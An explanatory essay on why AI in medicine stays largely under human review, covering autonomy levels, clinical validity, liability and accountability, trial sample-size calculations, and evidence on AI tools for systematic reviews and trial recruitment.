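# Clinical validity, accountability and human responsibility as limits on autonomous AI in medicine

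## What would it mean for medical AI to work on its own, and what holds it back?

Medical AI covers software that reads scans, summarises patient records, searches the research literature, suggests diagnoses and, in a few pilot schemes, renews prescriptions. Almost everywhere, a clinician, researcher or institution must still accept the software's output before it counts as a finding or reaches a patient, and must answer for it afterwards. Medical AI would work on its own if it could carry a task from question to accepted result or action without routinely needing a person, a condition called autonomous closure. Some of the obstacles are technical. The rest are normative constraints, which come from what medicine owes to people, such as safety, consent and someone who will answer for a mistake. These constraints would remain even if the software were very good.

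### One prescription at five levels of autonomy

When a patient's blood-pressure drug is due to run out next week, someone has to look at the recent readings and blood tests, decide whether the same drug at the same dose is still right, issue the prescription, and catch the error if the decision was wrong. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of systems that automate scientific work, defines five levels of autonomy, L0 to L4, by who controls a workflow, who executes it, who validates the result and who bears responsibility. The levels describe research, but they also apply fairly well to renewing a prescription.

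| Level | Who decides | Who does the work | Who checks | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0: human only | Clinician | Clinician | Clinician | Clinician and clinic |
| L1: human-led, AI-assisted | Clinician | Clinician, using an AI summary of readings and tests | Clinician | Clinician and clinic |
| L2: human-verified, AI-executed | Clinician, by accepting or rejecting | AI reviews the record and prepares the renewal | Clinician, before each renewal goes out | Clinician and clinic |
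| L3: AI-led, human-assisted | AI in ordinary cases, clinician in exceptions | AI | AI, with a clinician supervising and taking the difficult cases | Clinic and supervising clinician |
| L4: AI-autonomous | AI | AI | AI, with the institution auditing afterwards | Clinic, developer or another identifiable body |

The step from L2 to L3 matters most. At L2 the software may do nearly all the labour, but a person still accepts or rejects each result. According to the survey, a system reaches L3 only if it makes credible progress without anyone inspecting every consequential step, however many tasks it strings together. L2 oversight means prior approval, in which a person signs off before each action. Higher levels replace this with weaker oversight, either later review of each action or an audit of a sample.

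Under the survey's definition, L4 systems no longer need people for routine work, but governance, institutional oversight and audit after the fact may all continue. The survey treats L4 as an upper bound for analysis, not a description of any existing system. In the table, AI takes over the first three columns as the levels rise, but never the last one.

Other groups define the levels differently. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) has three levels for patient care, and its Level 3 is an agent that runs a whole clinical workflow, from checking image quality to scheduling the follow-up visit, and escalates only exceptions to a human. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) uses a six-step scale on which Level 3 is AI working alongside humans. In *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025), Level 3 is the highest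 level and includes a co-pilot for electronic health records. A vendor's claim to have reached "level 3" therefore means little unless one knows which scale the vendor is using.

*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), a paper on diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa, offers a simpler test. A diagnostic agent is autonomous if it analyses a patient's data without real-time clinician input, its output is meant to be acted on, and no human review is required before that action. By that test, the blood-pressure renewal becomes autonomous at L3. A discussion paper that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) released for comment similarly grades software by how independently it acts, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

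### Where medicine stands

*AutoResearch AI* places medicine and clinical research in early-to-middle L2. AI searches for evidence, screens trials, extracts data and runs statistical syntheses, and people verify the results and decide whether to accept them. The paper ranks fields higher if a computer can rerun and check their results. It describes its levels as "descriptive allocations of control and responsibility", and medicine's placement is the authors' judgement, made without a measuring instrument.

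People who build and use clinical systems give a similar account. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, implementers and clinicians in the United States between August and December 2025. Nearly all of them described constant human oversight, and one clinical AI researcher called current systems "0% autonomous". A typical example was an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators, which cut the clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five, but the clinician still reviews the settings before they take effect. The interviewees disagreed about what "agentic", the industry's preferred term for such products, means. Developers meant planning, memory and tool use, whereas clinicians meant automating a workflow with fixed steps. Twenty interviews cannot rule out exceptions, and the prescribing pilots are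 exceptions, but the interviews do show that practice lagged far behind the marketing.

The survey attributes medicine's place at this level to "normative exposure". Before anyone may act on a medical claim, it has to meet requirements for patient safety, clinical validity, regulatory standards, ethical oversight, liability and retained human responsibility. These requirements limit autonomy more than technical execution does. The term is useful, but it groups together different kinds of questions. Whether an output matches the patient's real condition is a question of fact, which more data can settle. Liability is a matter of law, which a legislature can change. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a paper on AI prescribing, points to H.R. 238, a bill in the US Congress under which AI systems could qualify as legally recognised prescribers. Whether a person ought to remain answerable is a moral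 question, which neither data nor legislation can settle.

AI's capabilities in late 2026 make the survey's answer more plausible than it would have been two years earlier. In October, *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case in stages. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes an "orchestrator" that runs a simulated panel of clinical experts, which chooses what to ask about the history, orders tests, reads the results and revises its working hypotheses. The researchers gave it 304 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 emergency-department cases. It correctly diagnosed 83.2% of the journal cases and 80.3% of the emergency cases, compared with 36.1% and 46.8% for doctors, according to *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026),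 and its estimated testing costs were between a third and a half of theirs.

The journal cases are highly unusual, so the doctors' 36% score doesn't show how well they diagnose ordinary cases. The emergency cases are a fairer comparison, and the gap there is still more than 30 percentage points. In both sets, though, a second AI agent supplied the answers from existing records. Nobody had to question a frightened or forgetful patient, and nobody received treatment based on the diagnosis. The team's next test is triage in the emergency waiting room of a Boston hospital. The study shows that diagnostic reasoning from a written record is no longer the obvious obstacle to autonomous medical AI, and it hardly ever was for routine renewals of blood-pressure prescriptions.

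### The constraints one by one

The World Health Organization's *Patient safety* (2023) defines patient safety as the absence of preventable harm and the reduction of unnecessary risk to an acceptable minimum. About one patient in ten is harmed in health care. More than half of that harm is preventable, and medication accounts for half of the preventable harm. Diagnostic errors occur in 5 to 20% of encounters between physicians and patients. Because ordinary care already causes preventable harm, safety is a reason to test AI before relying on it, but not automatically a reason to leave a task to people.

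The term "clinical validity" comes from genetic testing. *ACCE Reviews of Genetic Tests*, by Palomaki, McClain and Haddow, separates three properties of a test. Analytical validity means that the test measures what it is supposed to measure, accurately and reliably. Clinical validity means that the result detects or predicts the disorder. Clinical utility concerns whether using the test leaves people better or worse off. Their review of screening for cystic fibrosis carriers shows that clinical validity can be much lower than analytical validity. The laboratory test correctly identified about 98% of the samples that carried a mutation and worked equally well for everybody. Yet the recommended panel of mutations would detect 78% of non-Hispanic Caucasian carrier couples and only 42% of African American ones.

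Khoury and Dotson, in *Public Health Impact of Digital Health*, argue that the same questions apply to any digital tool that measures a state of health. For software that picks out patients whose prescription can safely continue, analytical validity means that it computes its output correctly and repeatably from the record. Clinical validity means that the patients it picks really are stable, and external validation checks this on patients and clinics not used to build the software. Utility would mean fewer strokes or fewer lapses in treatment. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017) counts a positive effect on health, which others would call utility, as part of "clinical validation", so two products can both be called "clinically validated" on quite different evidence.

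**Regulatory standards** are the conditions a product must meet before, and often after, it reaches the market. They are usually stricter when the stakes are higher. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum sorts medical software into four risk categories by how serious the patient's condition is and whether the software only informs care, drives it, or itself diagnoses or treats.

In **ethical oversight**, an independent research ethics committee (called an institutional review board in the United States) decides whether a study on people may go ahead. It considers consent, the balance of risk and benefit, and who bears the burden of taking part.

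**Retained human responsibility** means that people or institutions remain answerable for an outcome even when AI did the work. Liability is a related concept.

### Accountability, liability and moral responsibility

Suppose the renewed drug raises the patient's potassium to a dangerous level, and an unread blood test in the record would have given warning. Who is responsible? Following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* that this question has several meanings. The software is a cause of the harm, and so perhaps is the clinic that never connected it to the laboratory's results, but causing harm is not enough to make someone answerable for it. Someone also had the task of monitoring potassium, which is a responsibility that comes with a role.

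Liability is the legal obligation to compensate for harm. In common-law countries, patients establish it mainly by proving negligence, which means showing that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm falls within the scope of the duty. Courts usually judge whether a doctor breached the duty by the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent clinician would have done in the same circumstances.

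According to Porter and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they were a cause of it, could have chosen otherwise, and could have foreseen the consequences. A clinician who has thirty seconds for each renewal and cannot see the blood tests may sign every one with little control over the outcome and even less knowledge of what it might be.

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and accept its consequences. (Porter and colleagues use the word more narrowly, to mean deserving blame.) Accountability, legal liability and moral blame do not always occur together. A manufacturer may have to pay compensation for a defective product even though nobody there behaved badly. A doctor who approves an unsafe prescription renewal without proper checks is morally at fault, but owes no compensation if no one is hurt. A hospital can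 require a full explanation of that near miss without involving a court.

According to Porter and colleagues, none of the three can fall on the software. No legal system currently recognises an AI system as a legal person. The paper also assumes, in line with the prevailing view among philosophers, that AI is not a moral agent because it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. If both points hold, either people and institutions are responsible or no one is.

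Human responsibility does not require a person to approve every action. A hospital is responsible for its infusion pumps without a nurse authorising each drop, and an institution could in principle be responsible for an L4 prescribing system in the same way. Human approval does, however, change who is accountable. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* leaves accountability with the clinician who reviews and endorses an output. Without that review, accountability has to shift elsewhere. The clinicians surveyed for *The Clinician's Veto* would assign more liability to organisations than to individuals when the AI never escalates a case to a clinician.

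### Research and practice

The constraints on medical AI depend on whether it is used for practice or research. The standard distinction comes from HHS's *The Belmont Report*, a statement of research ethics that a US national commission completed in 1979. Practice means interventions designed solely to improve an individual patient's well-being, with a reasonable expectation of success. Research tests a hypothesis to contribute to generalizable knowledge, usually under a formal protocol.

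The same program can be used for medical practice or research. A clinic that uses it to control one patient's blood pressure is practising medicine. If the clinic has AI renew some patients' prescriptions and a physician renew others' to learn which works better, it is also doing research, and the commission's rule requires ethical review of any activity that includes an element of research. A doctor who departs from accepted practice is not doing research for that reason alone, but the commission wanted radically new procedures to be formally studied early on, and prescribing without a clinician could reasonably count as one.

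The distinction also helps explain why medical AI has advanced furthest in handling evidence. Software that screens published trials for a systematic review does not treat anyone, so it can do most of the work before any duty to a particular patient arises. That duty arises when the review informs a guideline or a treatment decision, and by then a screening mistake may already have changed the review's conclusion.

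## How do the limits differ from those on computational and laboratory research?

Medical AI has advanced furthest in working with published evidence, where no patient is yet at risk. *AutoResearch AI* attributes differences between fields to five variables: how freely researchers can manipulate what they study, how fast and cheap feedback is, whether they can observe intermediate states, whether they can reverse an action, and how much accountability the final claim carries. The survey ranks the computational and formal sciences highest, and places chemistry and materials science at advanced L2, biology at middle-to-advanced L2, and medicine at early-to-middle L2. It found no convincing evidence of L3 in any field.

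### A proof, a robot and a dose

The determinant and the permanent are both calculated from a square grid of numbers, called a matrix. For a two-by-two matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 matrix, the formulas have over six billion terms, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Mathematicians have long had a shortcut for the determinant. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has none, which specialists write as VP ≠ VNP.

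On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI separately published AI-written proofs of the conjecture, as Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n-by-n matrix by addition and multiplication takes at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations for large n, where c is a positive constant. This eventually exceeds any polynomial n^k, which equals 2^(k log n), because (log n)^(4/3) outgrows any fixed multiple of log n. Both proofs have versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Anthropic's version is about 73,000 lines long, according to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*.

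A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders. Its software uses published recipes to propose ways of making compounds that computer models predict to be stable. Robots mix and heat the ingredients, and the software identifies the product from how it scatters X-rays, then tries another recipe if the first failed. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported the first long run in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. According to Chemistry World, A-Lab performed 21 experiments a day over 17 days and made 41 of its 58 target compounds (71%).

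Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon objected to the X-ray analysis and joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton University to re-examine the results. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, published the full critique that March. The critics went through 43 products, found four recurring faults in the analysis and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials, as 404 Media reported. Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, defended the syntheses but conceded that "a human can perform a higher-quality [XRD] refinement", according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. (XRD is X-ray diffraction.)

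In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later withdrew the claim that the materials were new to science. They had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They also re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand, confirming 36 of the 40 reported successes and classing the other four as inconclusive, which lowers the success rate to a little over 60%. Reviewers checked the re-analysis, so there is support for A-Lab as a working synthesis robot, but its claim to discovery is not secure.

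In the medical case, suppose the patient whose blood-pressure prescription was about to run out takes an ACE inhibitor, a common type of drug that can raise potassium in the blood. The patient's blood pressure remains high, and an AI system recommends doubling the dose.

### What researchers can change, and how soon they learn from it

The proof is the easiest to **manipulate**. An AI system can rewrite a line, abandon a strategy or pursue a hundred in parallel, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. When Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem over 11 days in 2026, its early agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that their failed efforts still supplied about 7% of the substantive lines in the finished proof.

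A-Lab can vary ingredients, temperatures and heating times within the limits of its furnaces and powder supply. A clinician can also change a dose easily, but can't give the same patient both doses over the same month and compare the results. The patient's kidney function, other drugs and wishes narrow the options further.

Manipulability does not explain the whole ranking, however. Nobody can rerun the Earth's climate, yet the survey places Earth and environmental sciences above medicine, at selective-to-advanced L2. Their plentiful data and good simulators evidently compensate for much of this limitation.

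The proof checker Lean gives feedback almost at once, rejecting a faulty step as soon as it checks it. Before such tools, feedback in mathematics could be slow too. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Two months into an intensive review, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, which took Wiles a year to repair.

Berkeley Lab says A-Lab can process 50 to 100 times as many samples as a human. But that speed applied only to making powders and provisionally identifying them. It took outside chemists, a published critique and a correction to settle what the powders were and whether anyone had made them before.

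Biology has a similar boundary between computation and the laboratory. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in DNA databases, and CNN reported in early October that its function was still unknown. The search could run entirely on computers, but someone has to make the enzymes and observe them in a laboratory to learn what they do.

Some of the patient's results come fairly quickly. A blood test one or two weeks after the increase will show whether potassium has risen, and home readings will show within weeks whether blood pressure has fallen. But the treatment is meant to prevent strokes and heart attacks, which may be years away. If this patient never has a stroke, nobody can tell whether the higher dose prevented one. Finding out whether the AI's recommendations do more good than harm requires comparing large groups of patients.

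### Why the comparison may need 70,000 patients

Suppose a trial assigns patients at random to AI dose recommendations or to usual care, and researchers want to know whether the AI reduces serious adverse events over six months from 1.0% of patients to 0.8%. The usual approximation for the number of patients needed in each arm is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.010 and p₂ is 0.008. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5% in a two-sided test. Setting z₂ to 0.842 gives 80% power, meaning that the trial has a four-in-five chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The calculation then runs:

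n = 7.85 × (0.009900 + 0.007936) ÷ 0.000004 ≈ 35,000

The trial needs to be this large because the events are rare. With 35,000 patients in each arm, researchers would expect about 350 events under usual care and 280 with the AI. Chance alone typically shifts the difference between two such groups by about 25 events, so a true difference of 70 stands out, though not by a wide margin. In a trial a tenth as large, the expected difference would be only 7 events, and chance would typically shift it by about 8.

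The same method gives very different answers for different claims:

| Claim to test, at 80% power | Patients per arm |
|---|---|
| AI lowers average systolic blood pressure by 5 mmHg more than usual care | about 140 |
| AI cuts a common adverse event from 10% to 8% | about 3,200 |
| AI cuts serious adverse events from 1.0% to 0.8% | about 35,000 |
| AI is no worse than usual care, ruling out a rise from 1.0% to 1.2% | about 39,000 |
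| AI cuts serious adverse events from 1.0% to 0.9% | about 148,000 |

The blood-pressure figure is based on a standard deviation of 15 mmHg in patients' readings. The "no worse" figure is based on a true event rate of 1.0% in both arms and a 2.5% risk of wrongly passing an AI that raises the rate to 1.2%.

A developer can therefore show fairly cheaply that its software lowers blood pressure, but showing that it does so without causing more falls, kidney injuries or dangerous potassium levels is far more expensive. The "no worse" row matters most for autonomy, because a clinic that wants to stop reviewing each dose needs evidence that the AI isn't slightly more dangerous than its clinicians, though it may not need the AI to outperform them. For rare harms, that evidence costs as much as proof of an improvement.

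If clinics together enrolled 500 patients a week, a trial would take 140 weeks to recruit 70,000. With six months of follow-up for the last patients, it would last a little over three years. A software test usually takes seconds or minutes, and a computer can recheck a proof of 73,000 lines within hours. Faster computers shorten both tasks. Adding clinics can speed up a trial's recruitment, but more computing power can't shorten the six months of follow-up.

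Testing on simulated patients would be quicker, but someone would still have to show that real patients respond in the same way. For a harm that affects one patient in a hundred, that would require studying large numbers of real patients.

### What they can see and what they can undo

**Observability** is nearly complete in a Lean proof because every step is written out and checked by a small program called the kernel. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, so programmers have written independent kernels. According to Lean (2026), the project's own overview, disagreements between kernels expose bugs that a single kernel would not reveal. Root.cz reports that Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP passed three independently written checkers.

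Lean checks the statement that someone has encoded, but not whether it matches the claim in the accompanying paper. Medicine has a comparable gap between analytical and clinical validity. The gap is much easier to close in mathematics, because a specialist can read the definitions and the final statement without reading the thousands of lines in between. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a program to confirm that Claude's statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs.

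Seeing every step of a proof is also different from understanding the argument. In *Podcast about the Topic*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, another long-open problem. The company released the proof in October with a Lean version, so mathematicians could know that it was correct before they knew why. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, spent weeks with colleagues trying to understand the proof.

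A-Lab's software has data on what goes into the furnace and the X-ray pattern of what comes out. A pattern can fit more than one structure, and X-rays alone could not determine the structures of four of the compounds. Patients are even harder to observe. Potassium can rise without symptoms between blood tests, and a high blood-pressure reading may mean that the dose is too low or that the patient has stopped taking the tablets. An AI system with access only to the record may not be able to tell which, and doubling the dose would be the wrong response if the patient has stopped taking them.

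**Reversibility** in medicine depends on whether anyone detects the harm while it can still be undone. If an ACE inhibitor raises a patient's potassium, a clinician can lower the dose and the potassium will usually fall again. But if the patient has already fainted and broken a hip, or their heart has stopped, lowering the dose will not undo it. An ACE inhibitor with a blood test booked for next week is therefore a better candidate for automation than the same drug with no test booked, even if the AI is identical. An operation, or a decision not to investigate a possible cancer, leaves much less room for correction.

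Errors in computational and laboratory research can be almost completely corrected. Wiles repaired his proof. A-Lab's operators could discard a bad sample and weigh out more powder, and *Nature* could correct the paper. Other researchers may waste months building on a published error, but a medical error can leave a patient with the lasting effects of a stroke.

### How much the claim carries

The fifth variable, accountability for the final claim, differs from the others because it concerns what people owe each other when an error is missed. The November proofs show how little accountability mathematics can require. Anthropic's paper lists Claude as its only author, and the company's documentation stated that "No human mathematician has checked the proof", according to NDTV. The next day, Fortnow called it the most important complexity result of the year.

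That comes close to autonomous closure for the task of proving a stated theorem, and it goes beyond L2, where the survey places the formal sciences. The survey's main reservation about those fields was that AI systems are poor at judging which results matter. That judgment wasn't needed here, because Valiant had chosen the problem 47 years earlier.

When chemists challenged the word "novel" in A-Lab's claims, the research team had to defend its data in public and then correct the record. The team was accountable mainly to other scientists. A clinic that acts on an AI's dose recommendation owes an explanation to the patient as well, and may owe compensation.

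The survey treats this burden as medicine's main limit, but its comparison with economics and the social sciences gives some reason for doubt. It places those fields at the same early-to-middle L2 as medicine, although most of their studies do not involve treating anyone. The survey attributes their limits largely to the difficulty of establishing causes from messy data, which medicine also faces. The trial calculation suggests that slow and expensive feedback might keep medical AI at L2 for some decisions even if clinics faced no legal liability. Because the survey's levels do not separate the effects of accountability from those of these other difficulties, they do not show that accountability is the main limit.

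### A difference in kind or only in degree?

The three fields differ in degree on the first four variables, and they do not always rank as expected. For example, a potassium test gives a clearer and faster result than chemists got for some of A-Lab's powders. Better sensors could make patients easier to observe, and health systems that routinely compare treatments could make trials cheaper.

Errors in laboratory research, like errors in medicine, can harm people with rights, including people who never agreed to the risk. This kind of harm may not, then, make the limits on medicine different in kind. A pathogen that escapes from a laboratory endangers people nearby, so laboratories have biosafety rules that apply however competent the scientist or robot is. They also have rules against misuse. Zvi's *AI #196*, a November 2026 newsletter, notes a new national policy on nucleic acid screening,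 which checks orders for synthetic DNA and RNA for dangerous sequences.

Computational work can do harm without a laboratory. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that in December 2026, after advances in cryptography, US government agencies and a group of large technology companies issued joint statements urging a rapid move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. If someone finds a way to break the encryption on bank accounts or medical records, the people exposed have had no say. A proof checker does not protect them, because a correct method is what makes the attack possible.

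In one respect, medicine differs in kind from computational and laboratory research: treatment acts directly on a person. In a laboratory or on a computer, harm to people is a side effect, which researchers can try to contain by sealing the room, withholding the algorithm or testing it on invented data. A clinic can test dosing software on old records, but it can find out what a new dose does to a particular patient only by giving it to that patient.

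Laboratory animals, like patients, can suffer from experiments performed on them. Animal-welfare rules require researchers to limit that suffering, but allow them to harm an animal for the sake of knowledge or human health. Medicine does not treat patients this way. A doctor may not give a patient a dose known to be worse for them in order to improve the software for future patients, and even a reasonable risk ordinarily requires the patient's consent.

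This difference matters little for software that only screens published trials, and it does not settle who should choose a patient's dose. The clinic owes the patient good reason to think that the dose is right for that patient, and a well-tested machine may provide better reason than a tired clinician working from an incomplete record.

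## What stops AI from running medical research on its own?

AI systems can already do much of the desk work of medical research, from searching the literature to drafting manuscripts. When the research uses only published studies or existing datasets, the main obstacle to AI completing it alone is that early mistakes are hard to find later. Research on patients presents another obstacle because participants must consent, an independent committee must approve the study, and a qualified person must answer for each participant's medical care.

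### How one missed trial can change a review

A systematic review collects all the studies that address a question and, where possible, combines their results into one estimate. The work is slow. *Accelerating Clinical Evidence Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of 195 reviews, in which each review took an average of five experts and 67 weeks.

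Take the ACE inhibitor from the earlier example. A team wants to know whether doubling the dose makes dangerously high potassium more common. The team searches a database such as PubMed, screens the results for eligible trials, extracts the numbers of patients and events from each trial, and pools them. Imagine that three eligible trials exist:

| Trial | Events at doubled dose | Events at usual dose | Risk ratio |
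|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 1,000 patients | 20 of 1,000 | 1.50 |
| B | 24 of 1,000 | 18 of 1,000 | 1.33 |
| C | 45 of 1,500 | 28 of 1,500 | 1.61 |

The risk ratio is the risk at the doubled dose divided by the risk at the usual dose. A standard way to pool the trials is to average the logarithms of their risk ratios, giving each trial a weight of 1/v, where v is the variance:

v = 1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂

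Here a and b are the numbers of events in the two groups, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of patients. Trials with more events have a smaller variance and so count for more. An error with trial C alone changes the answer:

| What happens to trial C | Pooled risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The review includes it correctly | 1.50 | 1.10 to 2.04 |
| The search misses it | 1.42 | 0.94 to 2.14 |
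| The software extracts the wrong outcome | 1.14 | 0.94 to 1.38 |

With all three trials, the review finds that the doubled dose is riskier. Without trial C, the interval includes 1, so the review no longer rules out that the doses are equally safe. In the last row, the software has used the number of patients with any rise in potassium, say 150 and 140, instead of the number with a dangerous rise. Mild rises are common, so trial C's result appears very precise and its weight increases from 44% to 78%. The wrong figures then have the most influence on the combined result, and the narrower interval makes the review look more reliable.

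Wang and colleagues measured how often such errors occur in TrialMind, a system that searches for studies, ranks them and extracts their data. They tested it on 100 published reviews of cancer treatments, which together included 2,220 studies. TrialMind's searches found 78% of those studies on average. When it ranked 2,000 candidates for each review, more than 80% of the right studies appeared in the top 100. If the two rates multiply, a team that read only the top 100 would find a little under two-thirds of the studies in the original reviews.

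A comparison search based on manually chosen key terms found only 19% of the studies that human reviewers had included. The test used those studies as its standard, and skilled people had found them, so the result does not show that TrialMind searches four times as well as people.

TrialMind was least reliable at extracting study results, the data that matter most. For immunotherapy studies, it correctly extracted 95% of study design details but only 42% of results. A separate procedure for numerical results reached 65 to 84%, depending on the treatment. The system had invented the figure in only three of the 76 errors that the researchers classified. More often it took a real figure from the wrong place, such as the total number of patients in a trial when the review needed only those with lung cancer. A checker who only confirms that the number appears in the paper would miss these errors.

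Later human work does not necessarily correct an early error. Wang and colleagues also tested a setup in which GPT-4 found the relevant passages and people did the calculations. When GPT-4 picked the wrong passage, people could not get the right result, however carefully they calculated. Human judges, including computer scientists and doctors, preferred TrialMind's pooled results in 62.5 to 100% of comparisons, depending on the review.

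### When the software misses less than the reviewers

TrialMind dates from 2024, and a newer system called otto-SR makes far fewer errors. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* compares it with graduate-level researchers:

| Task | otto-SR | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible studies kept during screening | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Ineligible studies rejected | 97.9% | 98.1% |
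| Data points extracted correctly | 93.1% | 79.7% |

The screening test covered 32,357 records from five reviews and used the original reviewers' final decisions as the standard. The extraction test covered 4,495 data points, and adjudicators decided the correct values without knowing the source of each one.

The developers then used otto-SR to redo and update twelve reviews from Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews. The software screened 146,276 records and found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. The pooled effect became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in a third. Two people reviewed every discrepancy, so the software did not produce the final results alone.

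These results weaken one argument for keeping medical evidence synthesis at L2, where a person approves each step. If people miss 18% of eligible studies and the software misses 3%, accuracy is not a reason to have a person decide on every record. However, there is still little outside confirmation. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues found in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* that studies of such tools rarely describe safeguards that others can verify.

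### Systems that produce new studies

Other systems go beyond reviewing evidence and carry out their own studies. In *Towards a Medical AI Scientist*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe one that proposes an idea, writes and runs the code to test it, and drafts the paper. They tested it on 171 cases, made up of 19 research tasks with three published papers per task and three ways of setting the problem for each paper. The tasks used six types of data: images, video, health records, physiological signals, text and combinations of these.

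AI judges and three human experts scored the ideas without knowing which system had produced them. The experts gave the system about 4.4 out of 5 for novelty and 3.9 for usefulness when it worked from a fixed set of references. Only two AI judges scored how well the code matched the plan, giving it roughly 3.7 to 4.3. People assessed whether the code ran the first time. Ten experts and an AI reviewer then compared the finished papers with human-written ones and rated them close to the standard of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical imaging. The International Conference on AI Scientists accepted one of the papers after peer review.

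Clinical research usually involves more than testing a model on existing data. In one case, an AI system designed a model to grade diabetic eye disease from an existing set of images. It could score the model against the dataset's known answers, but it did not recruit patients or find out whether the model would improve anyone's sight. Reviewers can also rate a paper as novel and clear even if its finding would not hold in another hospital.

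Keenan's *When AI co-scientists accelerate the pace of science* describes a pilot at Melbourne Medical School in which three teams gave an AI system research goals and public datasets. A single run could involve hundreds of analytical steps and last up to twelve hours. Specialists who knew the data well then examined the system's findings.

One team studied proteins in amniotic fluid. The AI's main claim was that cells sort these proteins differently as pregnancy advances. The team found that this claim rested on a few samples with limited statistical support, and that there was a simpler explanation: different fetal tissues probably contribute to the fluid at different stages. Still, the AI's suggestions opened a new line of research. In the cancer genetics project, many of the AI's citations led to unrelated papers, and it sometimes misapplied the rules for judging whether a gene variant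 matters clinically. The team also found it hard to write simple criteria for checking such complex output. All three teams encountered spurious citations and unsupported hypotheses.

### Finding patients for a trial

Recruitment often delays clinical trials, and AI can help because much of the work is reading records. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, randomly assigned 4,476 patients to AI-assisted or manual screening for a heart failure trial and published the results in *JAMA*. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds*, AI-assisted screening identified 458 eligible patients in a fixed period, compared with 284 for manual screening. Thirty-five patients from the AI group joined the trial, compared with 19 from the manual group. If the groups were about equal in size, chance alone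 would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time.

Staff briefly reviewed the charts of patients the tool had marked as eligible, and these patients were telephoned by people who did not know how each one had been screened. Because the chart review covered only patients marked as eligible, the procedure as described gave staff no chance to notice when the tool wrongly rejected someone.

A larger trial shows that identifying the right patients may not be enough to raise enrolment. Mazor, Farhat and colleagues, in *Clinical trial notifications triggered by artificial intelligence-detected cancer progression*, randomised 20,707 people with cancer. For two-thirds of them, an AI system read the imaging reports and alerted the oncologist to suitable trials when the cancer seemed to be getting worse and treatment seemed likely to change. Enrolment was 2.20% with the alerts and 2.03% without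 them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two studies tested different interventions. In Boston somebody telephoned the eligible patients, whereas the cancer alerts left the next step to a busy oncologist.

AI does not outperform staff on every screening task. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* describes a randomised comparison using hundreds of patient records. People working with AI were the most accurate, followed by people alone and then AI alone, and using AI did not significantly shorten the review. *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention*, a meta-analysis, estimates that screening tools detect 91% of eligible patients and correctly reject 74% of ineligible ones. The confidence interval for the second figure runs from 33% to 94%, so a hospital cannot assume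 that another hospital's results will apply to its own records.

Much less evidence exists on running a trial once patients have joined. *Large Language Models Across the Clinical Trial Lifecycle* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found 71 studies of language models in trials, of which only about four (5.6%) concerned trial conduct.

### What researchers owe the people they study

Good Clinical Practice is the international standard for trials of medicines that companies intend to submit to regulators. Under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), participants' rights, safety and well-being take priority over the interests of science and society.

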